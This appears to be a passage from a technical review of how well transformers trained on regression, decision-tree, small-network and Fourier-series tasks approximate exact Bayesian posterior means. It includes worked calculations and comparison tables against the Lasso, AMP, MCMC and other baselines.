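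Chen and colleagues proposed that the first layer prepares the data and the later layers run gradient descent on the result. For each position j, the first layer would compute the average product of input and output:

r̂ⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ yᵢ.

For independent inputs with variance 1, the expected value of r̂ⱼ is the true weight wⱼ. The layer multiplies coordinate j of every input by r̂ⱼ, so coordinates that look irrelevant become small. Each head can handle a different group of coordinates, which would explain why all the heads matter.

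In terms of the original weights, a gradient step on the rescaled inputs is an ordinary gradient step with coordinate j multiplied by r̂ⱼ². A coordinate with a tenth of the correlation therefore has a learning rate a hundred times smaller. If gradient descent stops early, the irrelevant weights are still close to zero, though not exactly zero as in the Lasso. The method therefore needs no thresholding.

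Chen and colleagues prove that this method can beat ridge regression and ordinary gradient descent. For standard Gaussian inputs and nonzero weights of equal size, its error above the noise level is at most of order

σ²(s/n + ds²/n²),

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual rate for the Lasso, and the second dominates when there are fewer than about ds examples. With at least d examples, ridge regression has an error of at least order σ²d/n. The proof requires n to be at least of order s³d^(2/3), which is about 400 for their own task before counting constants and the number of gradient steps, so once again it doesn't reach short prompts.

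The method itself would also make large errors on short prompts, as the trained network does. In the task of Garg and colleagues, the estimate r̂ⱼ for an irrelevant position has a standard deviation of about √(3/n). The largest of the 17 irrelevant estimates is typically about 1.6 after five examples and 1.1 after ten, while the median size of a true weight is 0.67, so the first layer would often emphasise the wrong positions.

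To check whether trained networks prepare the data, Chen and colleagues took the first layer's output for new inputs and ran gradient descent on it. The error fell further when the network had four or eight heads than when it had one. This suggests that a multi-head first layer makes the regression easier, but many kinds of preprocessing besides weighting by correlation could do that. Their theory also leaves out the feedforward layers, where the other constructions put the thresholding.

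The head pattern doesn't rule out a thresholding algorithm in the later layers. LISTA-VM uses four heads in every layer, but constructions with ReLU attention need extra heads to handle negative residuals, and other forms of attention may not need them. However, neither ISTA nor LISTA-VM predicts that the first layer works differently from the rest.

### From thresholding to the posterior mean

A method can come close to the posterior mean without averaging over the posterior. *Transformers as Statisticians* gives an example with dense weights and two possible noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. The paper constructs a transformer that runs ridge regression with several penalties and keeps the fit that predicts best on a held-out part of the prompt. In an experiment, a trained transformer approached the Bayes error at both noise levels, so its predictions must have been close to the posterior mean,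 whatever procedure it used.

Sparse priors should benefit more from a step-by-step procedure than Gaussian ones do. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* explains why for simplified transformers that pass only a few numbers between examples. With a Gaussian prior, the remaining uncertainty about the weights doesn't depend on the values of those numbers. The measurements can therefore be fixed in advance, and one layer does as well as several with the same total budget. With a sparse prior, early evidence about the support changes which positions are worth checking next.

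Approximate message passing (AMP) is a step-by-step method that uses the prior directly. It looks much like ISTA, with two changes. One is a correction to the residuals, based on the residuals from the previous iteration. In large random problems, this makes each value uⱼ behave like the true weight plus Gaussian noise of a known variance τ². The other change replaces soft thresholding with the posterior mean of a single weight given its noisy value. For a spike-and-slab prior whose nonzero weights have variance 1, that is

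f(u) = P(w ≠ 0 | u) · u/(1 + τ²).

With τ = 1 and equal prior chances of a zero and a nonzero weight, f(1) is about 0.24, the same as in the one-weight example at the start. Soft thresholding with t = 1 gives zero for the same input. When the noise is small, f leaves large weights almost unchanged, while soft thresholding reduces them by t.

A feedforward layer can approximate f as well as it can compute S_t, so the architecture gives no strong reason to expect the Lasso in particular. The correction would also require a transformer to carry each example's residual from one layer to the next, but the transformer has space to store it.

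Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, studied whether training finds the right function. They used a network with the AMP steps built in, rather than a transformer, and trained only the function that replaces S_t in each layer. They proved that if the weights are independent under the prior and satisfy some mild conditions, training one layer at a time reaches the same error as AMP with the correct prior as the dimension goes to infinity.

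They also tested the network with 500 weights, each nonzero with probability 0.1, and 250 measurements with very little noise. After 15 layers the normalised error was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ for AMP with the correct prior. The learned functions had nearly the same shape as the optimal ones, although the network was not given the prior.

A network that matches AMP doesn't necessarily match the posterior mean. Theorists conjecture that AMP has the lowest error of any efficient algorithm for such problems, but only in the limit of many dimensions. When Karan and colleagues reduced the number of measurements to between 100 and 200 and let the network learn an extra matrix, it outperformed AMP, by a larger margin on smaller problems. A task with 20 weights is smaller still. Its prior also fixes the number of nonzero weights at three, which violates the theorem's assumption that the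 weights are independent.

When Karan and colleagues trained all the layers of their network at once, it got stuck with worse functions, so they had to train it layer by layer, initializing each layer from the one before. Researchers normally train all of a transformer's layers at once, so a transformer could fail to learn an AMP-like method even if it had the capacity to implement one.

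## Spike-and-slab regression checked against an enumerated posterior

The networks that came closest to the posterior mean in the previous section had the steps of a Bayesian algorithm built in. An ordinary transformer has to learn the posterior from examples alone, which is harder. Spike-and-slab regression is a good test of whether it can, because the posterior can be computed exactly when there are only a few variables.

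### One noisy weight

Suppose the weight w is zero with probability 0.85 and otherwise standard Gaussian, and we observe y = w + noise, where the noise has variance 0.25. Then y has variance 0.25 if w is zero and 1.25 if it isn't. At y = 1, the two densities are 0.108 and 0.239, and multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.092 and 0.036. The inclusion probability, which is the posterior probability that w is nonzero, is therefore 0.036 / (0.092 + 0.036) = 0.28. If w is nonzero, its posterior mean is y/1.25 = 0.8y, so the overall posterior mean is 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.22.

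For a single weight, the Lasso is soft thresholding. A threshold of t = 0.775 makes its estimate match the posterior mean at y = 1.

| y | Inclusion probability | Posterior mean | Soft thresholding, t = 0.775 | t needed to match the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.57 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
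| 3 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 0.60 |

At y = 2, the Lasso's prediction of 1.22 raises the expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.36. A smaller threshold would fix this but would let through too much noise at y = 1.

Soft thresholding can't match the posterior mean with any single threshold, because the two functions have different shapes. Between y = 1 and y = 1.5, the posterior mean rises by 0.67, more than the 0.5 rise in y, but the output of soft thresholding never rises faster than y. The slope of the posterior mean is the posterior variance of w divided by the noise variance, which can exceed one when the data leave it unclear whether w is zero. For large y, the posterior mean shrinks the observation by a fifth, while soft thresholding subtracts a fixed amount.

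Tuning the penalty separately for each dataset doesn't solve the problem. If the inputs are orthogonal and equally scaled, the Lasso applies the same threshold to every weight, so a dataset with one estimate near 1 and another near 2 needs two thresholds at once. *From Estimation to Sampling for Bayesian Linear Regression with Spike-and-Slab Prior* (2023) attributes the spike-and-slab prior's advantage to its two scales, one for negligible weights and one for the rest. The Laplace prior behind the Lasso has only one. But *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020) points out that the Lasso selects variables automatically, while a spike-and-slab prior usually requires an extra step, such as a cutoff on the inclusion probabilities.

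### LinearPFN's prior

In *LinearPFN*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) trained a prior-data fitted network on this kind of regression. Their model includes main effects (ordinary linear weights) and pairwise interactions (weights on products of two predictors). Under a restriction called strong heredity, an interaction can be nonzero only if both of its predictors have nonzero main effects.

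The simulator draws each active main effect from a Gaussian with variance cσ², where σ² is the noise variance and c sets the typical size of the effects. Interactions have half that variance. Both c and σ² are drawn afresh for each dataset. Because the effect variances are proportional to σ², and σ² has an inverse-gamma prior, the prior is conjugate, meaning that the weights and the noise variance can be integrated out in closed form.

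For a given set of active effects, let Z hold the corresponding columns of data, and let V₀ be the diagonal matrix of their prior variances divided by σ². The posterior mean of the active weights is again a ridge solution,

m = V Zᵀy, with V = (V₀⁻¹ + ZᵀZ)⁻¹,

and the marginal likelihood given c is proportional to

(|V| / |V₀|)^½ · b^(−a), with a = a₀ + n/2 and b = b₀ + ½(yᵀy − mᵀZᵀy).

Here n is the number of observations, and a₀ and b₀ are the constants of the inverse-gamma prior. The factor in b raises the marginal likelihood when the fit is close, and the ratio of determinants lowers it for extra effects. Only c has to be integrated numerically, over 20 grid points. The exact posterior weights each active set by its prior probability times its marginal likelihood.

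The number of active sets limits this calculation. Five predictors have five main effects and ten interactions, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 active sets, and strong heredity reduces these to 1,450. Ten predictors have 55 effects and 2⁵⁵, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, active sets. Strong heredity still leaves about 3.6 × 10¹³, which would take more than a year to evaluate for one dataset, even at a microsecond each. Schiekiera and colleagues stopped at five predictors, though six would have given only 40,069 active sets under strong heredity.

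### Three outputs and three losses

The network has 31.5 million parameters and trained on 2.4 million simulated datasets, each with 2 to 30 predictors and 20 to 2,000 rows. It gives every cell of the data table its own vector. In each layer, a cell first uses information from its row and then from its column. Three small networks turn the result into three kinds of output:

- **Inclusion probabilities.** The simulator records which effects were active, and the loss is the log loss on these labels, so the best output is the exact inclusion probability. Melikechi (2026), in *Prior-data fitted networks for variable selection*, proves this for any yes-or-no quantity.
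- **Coefficients.** The loss is the squared distance from the simulated coefficients, so the best output is their posterior mean. This equals the inclusion probability times the mean of the coefficient when it is active, as in 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.22 above.
- **A predictive distribution.** As in other prior-data fitted networks, the loss is the log loss on held-out outcomes. The posterior-mean coefficients give the centre of this distribution but not its width, which also depends on the noise and on how the coefficients' uncertainties are correlated.

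The losses train mostly the same network weights, and each seems to help the others. When Schiekiera and colleagues retrained the network without the log loss, both selection and coefficient estimates became slightly worse, though they compared only one training run with the log loss and one without it.

### Six tests against the exact posterior

Schiekiera and colleagues fixed six criteria before training the final model, and the network met all six. The comparisons with the exact posterior used fresh datasets from the prior with three or five predictors, while the coverage test also included larger datasets.

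| What the criterion measures | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the exact posterior's improvement in log loss, in the worst group of datasets | at least 0.95 | 0.9605 |
| Error in the coverage of predictive intervals | at most 0.03 | 0.0005 |
| Correlation with the exact posterior-mean coefficients | at least 0.99 | 0.9931 |
| Difference in AUC from the exact posterior | at least −0.01 | −0.0026 |
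| Excess calibration error over the exact posterior | at most 0.01 | 0.0034 |
| Resolution, relative to the exact posterior | at least 0.90 overall and 0.85 for each type of effect | 0.9640 |

The first criterion measures improvement over a Gaussian fitted to the outcomes without using the predictors. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random active effect above a random inactive one. Calibration error is the typical gap between the inclusion probabilities and how often effects with those probabilities are active. Resolution measures how well the probabilities separate active effects from inactive ones.

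A forecast that ignores the predictors can have nearly perfect coverage, so the figure of 0.0005 is weak evidence that the network found the posterior. The correlation of 0.9931 is stronger evidence, but the network's coefficients could still differ from the exact ones by about 12% of the coefficients' overall spread.

The criteria also compare the inclusion probabilities only in aggregate. Melikechi compared them directly for CD-PFN, a related network trained on a much broader prior that includes nonlinear effects. The test used linear datasets with 8 to 12 predictors and no interactions, which have at most 4,096 active sets, few enough to enumerate. CD-PFN's inclusion probabilities were off by 0.19 on average, and mostly too low. After two hours of further training on the linear prior, the average error fell to 0.03, and most of the drop in training loss came in the first minute. The original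 errors were therefore largely due to CD-PFN's broader training prior.

LinearPFN's errors were larger on harder data. Schiekiera and colleagues took predictors from real datasets and simulated outcomes from the prior, deliberately including many datasets with unusually strong or numerous effects. On the 2,299 datasets with at most five predictors, the average coefficient error was 0.050 for the exact posterior and 0.065 for the network, so the network is close to the posterior but clearly distinguishable from it. One likely reason for the gap is that some of these datasets are rare in training. The rarest type makes up about 0.013% of draws, which would be about 300 of the 2.4 million training datasets.

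### Ten thousand datasets and five classical methods

The full benchmark has 10,000 datasets built from 383 real predictor tables, mostly from economics and other social sciences. The five competitors include the Lasso and stability selection, which keeps the effects that the Lasso picks most often on random halves of the data. Two others, hierNet and glinternet, are versions of the Lasso that enforce heredity, and the fifth, SuSiE, approximates a Bayesian posterior. LinearPFN selects every effect with an inclusion probability above one half. F₁ is the harmonic mean of the share of selected effects that are active and the share of active effects that are selected.

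| Method | AUC | F₁ | Coefficient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearPFN | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.041 |
| hierNet | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.042 |
| SuSiE | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.051 |
| Lasso | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.049 |
| Stability selection | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.068 |
| glinternet | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.044 |

LinearPFN is much better at selecting effects but only ties with hierNet on coefficient error. LinearPFN has an advantage because the outcomes come from the prior it was trained on. The Lasso has the lowest F₁ because it selects many inactive effects, yet its coefficient error is only about 20% higher than LinearPFN's. Small false coefficients add little to the average error, but each one counts as a full selection error.

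Schiekiera and colleagues then changed the data in three ways without retraining the network. When all active effects of the same type had the same magnitude, none was close to zero, so selection was easier and LinearPFN's F₁ rose to 0.85. Noise with heavier tails made almost no difference. Adding many large interactions barely changed F₁ but raised LinearPFN's coefficient error to 0.064, higher than that of the Lasso (0.061), hierNet (0.060) and glinternet (0.059). LinearPFN still had the highest AUC and F₁ in all three tests.

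However, all three variants kept strong heredity, the prior's most restrictive assumption. It gives zero prior probability to an interaction without its main effects, so the exact posterior can never include one, however much data there is. *SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) shows how much such an assumption can matter in a nonlinear setting. When Luo gave more prior weight to functions in which variables act only through interactions, the network's detection rate for such variables rose from 0.06 to 0.36. A larger network reached 0.52.

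### Comparison with MCMC

For more than five predictors, the reference is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves randomly among active sets and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Schiekiera and colleagues ran it on 300 of the benchmark datasets, and 93% of the runs met their convergence criteria. Compared with the sampler, LinearPFN's F₁ was 0.050 lower, its AUC was 0.008 lower, and its coefficient error was 0.009 higher.

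That last difference is much larger than LinearPFN's lead of 0.001 over hierNet. If the 300 datasets are typical, the posterior mean would clearly beat the best classical method at estimating coefficients, and LinearPFN misses most of that improvement. LinearPFN's main advantage over MCMC is speed. MCMC took a median of 57 seconds per dataset, about nine times as long as LinearPFN on the same processor, and LinearPFN needs 0.03 seconds on a graphics processor.

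The two methods also mostly agreed on seven published datasets with real outcomes. Their inclusion probabilities correlated at 0.972, and they made the same selection for 272 of 278 possible effects. The largest disagreement was on a body-fat dataset with strongly correlated predictors, where one inclusion probability differed by 0.60. The true active effects in these datasets are unknown, so the comparison only tests whether LinearPFN approximates the posterior for its own prior.

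### A hundred features and a strong Lasso

The Lasso looks much better in the sparse-recovery experiment of *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. Each task had 100 weights and 400 to 500 observations with noise variance 1. The model was a set transformer, which treats the observations as an unordered set. For each weight, it multiplied a predicted magnitude by a predicted gate between 0 and 1.

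The score was the cosine similarity between the estimated and true weight vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The Lasso scored close to 1 at every level of sparsity. After 100 passes through the training data, the transformer scored above 0.85 when at most 60% of the weights were zero, and lower on sparser tasks. It came close to the Lasso after 500 passes.

The higher dimension can't by itself explain why this network did worse than LinearPFN, because LinearPFN's 30 predictors already give 465 possible effects. The tasks here are also easier in that each has at least four times as many observations as weights. With 450 observations, the least-squares error in each weight has a variance of about 1/349. If the nonzero weights have variance 1, least squares would score about 0.97 with five nonzero weights and above 0.99 with 95. Least squares ignores sparsity, yet it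 would do nearly as well as the Lasso. A network that scores 0.85 has not yet learned ordinary regression, let alone how to use a sparse prior. In the noiseless three-sparse task, by contrast, the prior makes a very large difference after five examples.

The set transformer's training data were also less varied. It made 500 passes over a fixed collection of 5,400 tasks, or 2.7 million tasks counting repeats. That is slightly more than LinearPFN processed, but LinearPFN trained on over 400 times as many different tasks. Repeating the same tasks makes it easier for a network to memorise them instead of learning a general method.

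The most important difference is probably the loss. LinearPFN learns from the true coefficients and from labels that mark which effects are active. The set transformer's loss measures only how well the estimated weights reproduce the outcomes of the observations the network received as input. For each task, the least-squares fit minimises this loss, and nothing in it favours closing the gates. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore return the least-squares weights instead of the posterior mean. Scoring the predictions on held-out observations would have corrected this without revealing the support.

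The metric also favours the Lasso. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a weight vector, so much of the Lasso's usual bias, which shrinks weights towards zero, does not lower its score. Small false coefficients barely lower it either, although they gave the Lasso the lowest F₁ in the LinearPFN benchmark.

Finally, the set transformer represents each observation with a single vector, while LinearPFN uses a vector for each cell. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) isolates this difference by training both kinds of network on the same linear priors. On sparse tasks, the network with a vector per cell came substantially closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor, and almost all of the gap came from errors in the estimated coefficients. On dense tasks, the gap was negligible. Garg and colleagues' network also puts all 20 coordinates of an input into one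 vector, which may partly explain why it does poorly on short sparse prompts. Training a network with a vector per cell on the three-sparse task would test this.

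## Sign vectors, low-rank matrices, decision trees and small networks

With five predictors, Schiekiera and colleagues could check their network against the exact posterior. For several other kinds of function, researchers compared transformers only with a proxy estimator or with samples from an approximate posterior. On some of these tasks, a short calculation gives the error of the exact posterior mean, and that error is often far below the proxy's.

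### Weights of plus or minus one

Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their proxy for the Bayesian solution is the weight vector that fits the examples while keeping the largest absolute weight as small as possible. This method needs about d/2 examples to recover d weights.

The figure of d/2 comes from the geometry of a cube. Each sign vector is a corner of the cube of vectors with all weights between −1 and 1, and the proxy can fail only if another vector in the cube also fits the examples. For Gaussian inputs, the chance of success after k examples equals the chance that d − 1 fair coin tosses give fewer than k heads. With 20 weights, the chance of success is 1% after five examples, 50% after ten and 99% after 15.

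With Gaussian inputs, one noiseless example determines the whole sign vector. Two different sign vectors give the same output only if the input coordinates where they differ, multiplied by their signs in either vector, sum to exactly zero, which has probability zero. The error of the exact posterior mean therefore falls from 1 to 0 at k = 1.

For example, suppose the true weights are (1, −1), the input is (0.7, 0.2) and the output is 0.5. The four possible sign vectors give outputs of 0.9, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.9, so only the true one fits. The proxy gives (0.56, 0.56), which has the wrong sign for the second weight.

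With 20 weights there are about a million sign vectors, and their outputs lie close together. Ordinary 32-bit numbers are usually precise enough to distinguish them, but a trained network is less precise. If its internal error were 0.0006 of the output variance, as on dense linear functions with 40 examples, each output would provide at most about 5.4 bits of information. Identifying one vector takes 20 bits, so even an ideal method would need at least four examples. Imprecision could therefore explain errors on the first few examples, but not a need for ten.

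### What the sampled posterior can show

Panwar and colleagues also compared the transformer with a posterior mean estimated by sampling on smaller tasks, with eight sign weights or a 4 × 4 low-rank matrix, and found the two close. They sampled with NUTS (the No-U-Turn Sampler), which explores the posterior using the gradient of its log density.

NUTS needs a gradient, and a sign vector has none because a weight can't move gradually from −1 to +1. Using NUTS on this task therefore means replacing the two allowed values with a continuous distribution. It also means assuming some noise in the outputs, because without it the posterior has no ordinary density. So the agreement is with the posterior of a somewhat different problem, and the paper doesn't state the prior or the noise variance that the sampler used.

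The posterior depends heavily on the choice of noise. In the two-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 changes the posterior mean from (1, −1) to about (0.84, −0.08). With eight weights, the exact noiseless posterior identifies the vector from one example. With noise, this takes at least two examples if the standard deviation is 0.1, and at least six if it is 1.

If the transformer's error and the sampler's error were both near zero from the first example, their agreement would be good evidence that the transformer finds the exact posterior. If both errors fell gradually, both methods would be missing information that the first example contains. A gradient-based sampler can get stuck near one of the 256 separate peaks in a continuous version of the sign prior. Averaging over the 256 sign vectors takes almost no computing time, so sampling is unnecessary here.

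Sampling suits the low-rank task better because a rank-one matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, whose entries can vary continuously. The sampler still has trouble when there is very little noise, because the posterior is then concentrated on a thin surface that is hard to follow.

### Low-rank and repeated weights

In the full low-rank task, the 100 weights are the entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one. The proxy is nuclear-norm minimisation, which chooses, from the matrices that fit the examples, the one with the smallest sum of singular values. This sum tends to be small for low-rank matrices. Panwar and colleagues used a 24-layer transformer, twice the usual depth, and its error was lower than the proxy's.

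The column and the row have ten entries each, but doubling one and halving the other leaves the matrix unchanged, so there are only 19 free numbers. Nineteen noiseless examples generally leave a finite number of candidate matrices, and the twentieth rules out all but the true one. For the other priors too, the posterior needs one more example than there are free numbers. Three-sparse vectors have three free numbers and sign vectors have none.

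| Task | Posterior mean | Proxy | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nonzero weights out of 20 | 4 | Lasso, about 15 | 20 |
| 20 sign weights | 1 | Smallest largest weight, about 10 | 20 |
| Rank-one 10 × 10 matrix | 20 | Nuclear norm, about 57 | 100 |

The table gives the number of noiseless examples each method needs. The proxy figures for sparse vectors and matrices come from general guarantees, so the proxies may need fewer. A transformer could beat nuclear-norm minimisation after 30 examples and still have a large error when the posterior mean would have none. The result does show that the network was not simply running nuclear-norm minimisation.

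All three proxies are built from the smallest convex shape that contains the simplest allowed vectors, such as those with a single nonzero weight. Each proxy is the fit that requires the least enlargement of its shape. Panwar and colleagues designed another task, in which the weight vector repeats a shorter vector, to violate the convexity conditions that guarantee recovery.

If weights repeat at the same positions in every prompt, one can compute the Bayesian posterior by adding up the input coordinates that share a weight and solving a smaller regression. With ten Gaussian weights that each appear twice, ten examples are enough to determine them, while least squares on all 20 coordinates still has an error of about a half. A transformer's error after ten examples would therefore show whether it had learned to use the repetition.

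### Decision trees

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on decision trees with 20-dimensional inputs. Each tree applies four tests in a row to an input, and each test checks whether one coordinate is positive. The results lead to one of 16 leaves, whose value is the output. The coordinates to test are chosen at random, and the leaf values are drawn from a standard Gaussian.

They compared the transformer with greedy tree learning, which chooses one test at a time to reduce the variance of the outputs, and with XGBoost, which adds up many small trees. Only the signs of the inputs matter, so they also ran both baselines on the signs alone. The errors after 100 examples were:

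| Method | Given the inputs | Given only their signs |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |

Both baselines, greedy tree learning and XGBoost, were tuned for 100 examples. The XGBoost search covered the number of trees, the learning rate and the depth. Greedy learning on the full inputs did best when limited to depth 2, although the true trees have depth 4.

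Greedy learning has trouble because the first test explains little by itself. Each side of the test leads to eight leaves with unrelated values, which mostly average out, so the test explains about 6% of the variance on average and less than 3% about half the time. With 100 examples, the most misleading of 19 irrelevant coordinates would typically seem to explain about 4% by chance, so greedy learning will often start with the wrong test.

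The transformer can learn from its training data that every threshold is zero, that the depth is four and that the outputs have no noise. Baselines that are given the signs get only the first of these facts. The remaining difference between 0.31 and 0.12 may come from the transformer's more accurate prior rather than from a better general method for learning trees.

There are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the 15 tests, too many to enumerate, but we can estimate the error of the posterior mean. Without noise, two examples with the same output almost certainly come from the same leaf, so we can group the examples by leaf using their outputs. The chance that a new input reaches a leaf with no examples is at most 0.16%.

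Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the tests just above the leaves. About 12 examples reach each of these tests, and a wrong coordinate remains possible only if it splits them exactly as the right one does. On average, about 0.06 wrong coordinates per test do so. Such a coordinate disagrees with the right one on half of new inputs, where averaging the two leaf values gives an error of about 0.5. This adds about 0.015 to the overall error, and the missing leaves bring the total to roughly 0.02.

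So the transformer's error is about six times the best possible, though less than half that of the best baseline. Its lower error than XGBoost shows that it exploits the prior much better, but does not show how close it is to the posterior mean. Here, most of its error appears to be a Bayes gap.

### Two-layer networks

The last task of Garg and colleagues uses random neural networks as the functions to learn. Each network has 20 inputs and 100 hidden ReLU units, and outputs a weighted sum of those units. The baseline trains a new network of the same shape on the examples in each prompt, using 5,000 steps of Adam, a variant of gradient descent. After 100 examples, the transformer and the baseline both have an error of 0.17.

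This looks like evidence that the transformer runs something like gradient descent, but the prior provides another explanation. The output is a sum of 100 independent random terms, so the functions are close to draws from a Gaussian process. If θ is the angle between two inputs x and x′, the covariance of their outputs is

|x| |x′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Half of the variance comes from a part that is linear in the input, and about a third comes from a multiple of the input's length. Together, these two parts have only 21 coefficients. A method that learned them perfectly and nothing else would have an error of 0.17.

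The posterior mean can do only slightly better. A standard approximation splits the covariance into independent components whose shares of the variance are λᵢ, and finds the number κ for which

Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = k.

The expected error after k examples is then about kκ. For k = 100 this gives 0.15, so both the transformer and the baseline are close to the best possible error. Most of what they get wrong is too complicated for any method to learn from 100 examples.

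Garg and colleagues also tested the transformer on linear functions without retraining it. The last column below gives the error that the same Gaussian-process approximation predicts for a Bayesian method that still assumes the two-layer prior.

| Examples | Transformer | Network trained with Adam | Predicted Bayesian error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
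| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

Least squares has no error from 20 examples onward because it assumes that the function is linear. The transformer was trained on functions that are only partly linear, so a Bayesian method with the same prior would also need more examples. The transformer's errors are about what that method would give, but they are also close to those of gradient descent, so they don't show which of the two methods it resembles more. Comparing predictions on individual prompts could help distinguish between the two.

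### Gradient descent as limited Bayesian inference

If Panwar and colleagues are right about limited capacity, the two descriptions are compatible, because gradient descent would be the closest a network of that size can get to the posterior mean.

Part of this hypothesis follows from the training loss, because among networks of a given size, the one with the lowest loss is closest to the posterior mean. The hypothesis goes further by implying that the best small network resembles gradient descent, and that trained networks fall short of the posterior mean because of their size rather than because training failed.

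Dense linear functions provide a simple example. Suppose a method can take only one gradient step from zero, so that its weights are c Xᵀy for some step size c. With standard Gaussian inputs and weights and no noise, its normalised error is

1 − 2ck + c²k(k + d + 1).

The best step size is c = 1/(k + d + 1), which gives an error of (d + 1)/(k + d + 1). With 20 weights and 20 examples, the error is 0.51, while the posterior mean has none. Averaging the products of inputs and outputs (c = 1/k) gives an error of 1.05, which is worse than always predicting zero. The best step size is smaller than 1/k because it accounts for the prior and the method's limits.

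The results of Akyürek and colleagues are consistent with this, since their shallowest networks came closest to one gradient step and their deeper ones to the optimum. The improvement Garg and colleagues saw with larger networks is also consistent with it. But with a Gaussian prior and no noise, gradient descent from zero also converges to the posterior mean, so a larger network might be closer to Bayesian inference only because it can take more gradient steps.

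The hypothesis is harder to apply to decision trees. A tree's tests change abruptly at zero, so ordinary gradient descent can't adjust which coordinate a test uses. Yet the transformer learned to predict trees far better than either baseline. If the transformer uses the best method its capacity allows, that method probably isn't gradient descent on a tree's parameters.

Direct evidence also shows that training can be the limit. When Garg and colleagues trained a network on 50-dimensional linear functions from the start, the loss barely fell in 500,000 steps. When they began with easier functions and gradually increased the difficulty, as they usually did, the same network came close to the optimum in the same number of steps. The network had the capacity for a nearly Bayesian solution in both cases, but training reached it only with the easier start.

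## Random Fourier series and other fixed sets of basis functions

Training is harder with curved functions, because the network must also learn which curves to expect. Panwar and colleagues tested several priors over such functions for which the network can still be compared with an exact solution. In each prior, every function is a weighted sum of the same fixed basis functions, and only the weights change from prompt to prompt. If the weights are Gaussian, the posterior mean has a simple formula, however curved the functions are.

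### A Fourier series with Gaussian coefficients

A Fourier series builds a function from a constant and waves of increasing frequency. Panwar and colleagues used

f(x) = a₀ + Σₙ [aₙ cos(nπx/L) + bₙ sin(nπx/L)],

where n runs from 1 to N = 10, L = 5, and the inputs lie between −5 and 5. All 21 coefficients come independently from a standard Gaussian. The lowest frequency completes one cycle over the interval and the highest completes ten.

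Let φ(x) be the list of the 21 basis functions' values at x, and let w be the list of coefficients, so that f(x) = w·φ(x). The function is curved in x but linear in w, so this is linear regression with φ(x) in place of x. After k noiseless examples, the only possible coefficients are those that satisfy Φw = y, where the rows of Φ are φ(x₁) to φ(x_k). As with dense linear functions, the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the shortest of these vectors. This minimum-norm fit is therefore the posterior mean, and for up to 21 distinct inputs it equals

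ŵ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y.

The prior is also a Gaussian process, because the function's values at any set of inputs are sums of the same Gaussian coefficients. Its kernel, the covariance between the values at x and x′, is φ(x)·φ(x′). Since cos a cos b + sin a sin b = cos(a − b), this simplifies to

K(x, x′) = 1 + Σₙ cos(nπ(x − x′)/L).

The entries of ΦΦᵀ are values of this kernel, so we can also write the best prediction without the coefficients, as Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) with α = (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y. This is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel, one centred on each example. At zero distance the kernel equals 11, the prior variance of f(x), because the constant and the ten frequencies each contribute 1.

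Each example removes one of the 21 unknown directions in w. The exact normalised error after k examples therefore lies between (21 − k)/22 and (22 − k)/22 until it reaches zero at k = 21. It is about 0.9 after two examples and just over a half after ten, much like the error on dense linear functions in 20 dimensions. Here, though, the network receives only x and must compute the 21 features itself.

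Panwar and colleagues found that the usual 12-layer transformer came close to the exact posterior mean, and that models with 18 and 21 layers came closer. This fits their suggestion that a larger network can approximate Bayesian inference better. The regression may also need many steps when k is near 21. With 21 random inputs, the widest gap between neighbours is typically about 1.7, while the highest frequency has a wavelength of 1. The examples still determine the function inside that gap, but only through small differences elsewhere, so small arithmetic errors in the network can become large prediction errors.

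### Learning the basis and solving the regression

Because the basis never changes, the trained network can store it in its weights and only has to infer the coefficients, which are new in each prompt, from the examples.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, looked for this division inside trained transformers. Their basis was a fixed random neural network, one to four layers deep, that turned a 20-dimensional input into 5, 20 or 80 features. The target in each prompt was a sum of these features with new Gaussian weights, sometimes with added noise. The best predictor is again ridge regression, now on the features, and the standard 12-layer transformers consistently matched its error.

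Linear probes test whether a linear function of a layer's internal state can reproduce a given quantity. Here they recovered the features best from the lower layers, and deeper bases took more layers to compute. For a four-layer basis with low noise, the features appeared at layer 5 at the input positions and at layer 6 at the output positions. The ridge prediction became easier to recover with each layer, seemingly starting at layer 7.

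A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Guo and colleagues also tested the upper layers separately. They took a transformer trained on a three-layer basis, removed its first four layers, and gave the rest ordinary linear regression problems through a small trainable adapter. The upper layers were nearly optimal when the adapter was a one-layer transformer. A one-layer transformer trained by itself had an error of 1.01, about as bad as always predicting zero, so the upper layers must have been doing most of the regression.

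If the Fourier model works in the same way, extra layers could help by computing the waves more accurately or by giving the regression more steps. The comparison of 12, 18 and 21 layers can't distinguish these explanations.

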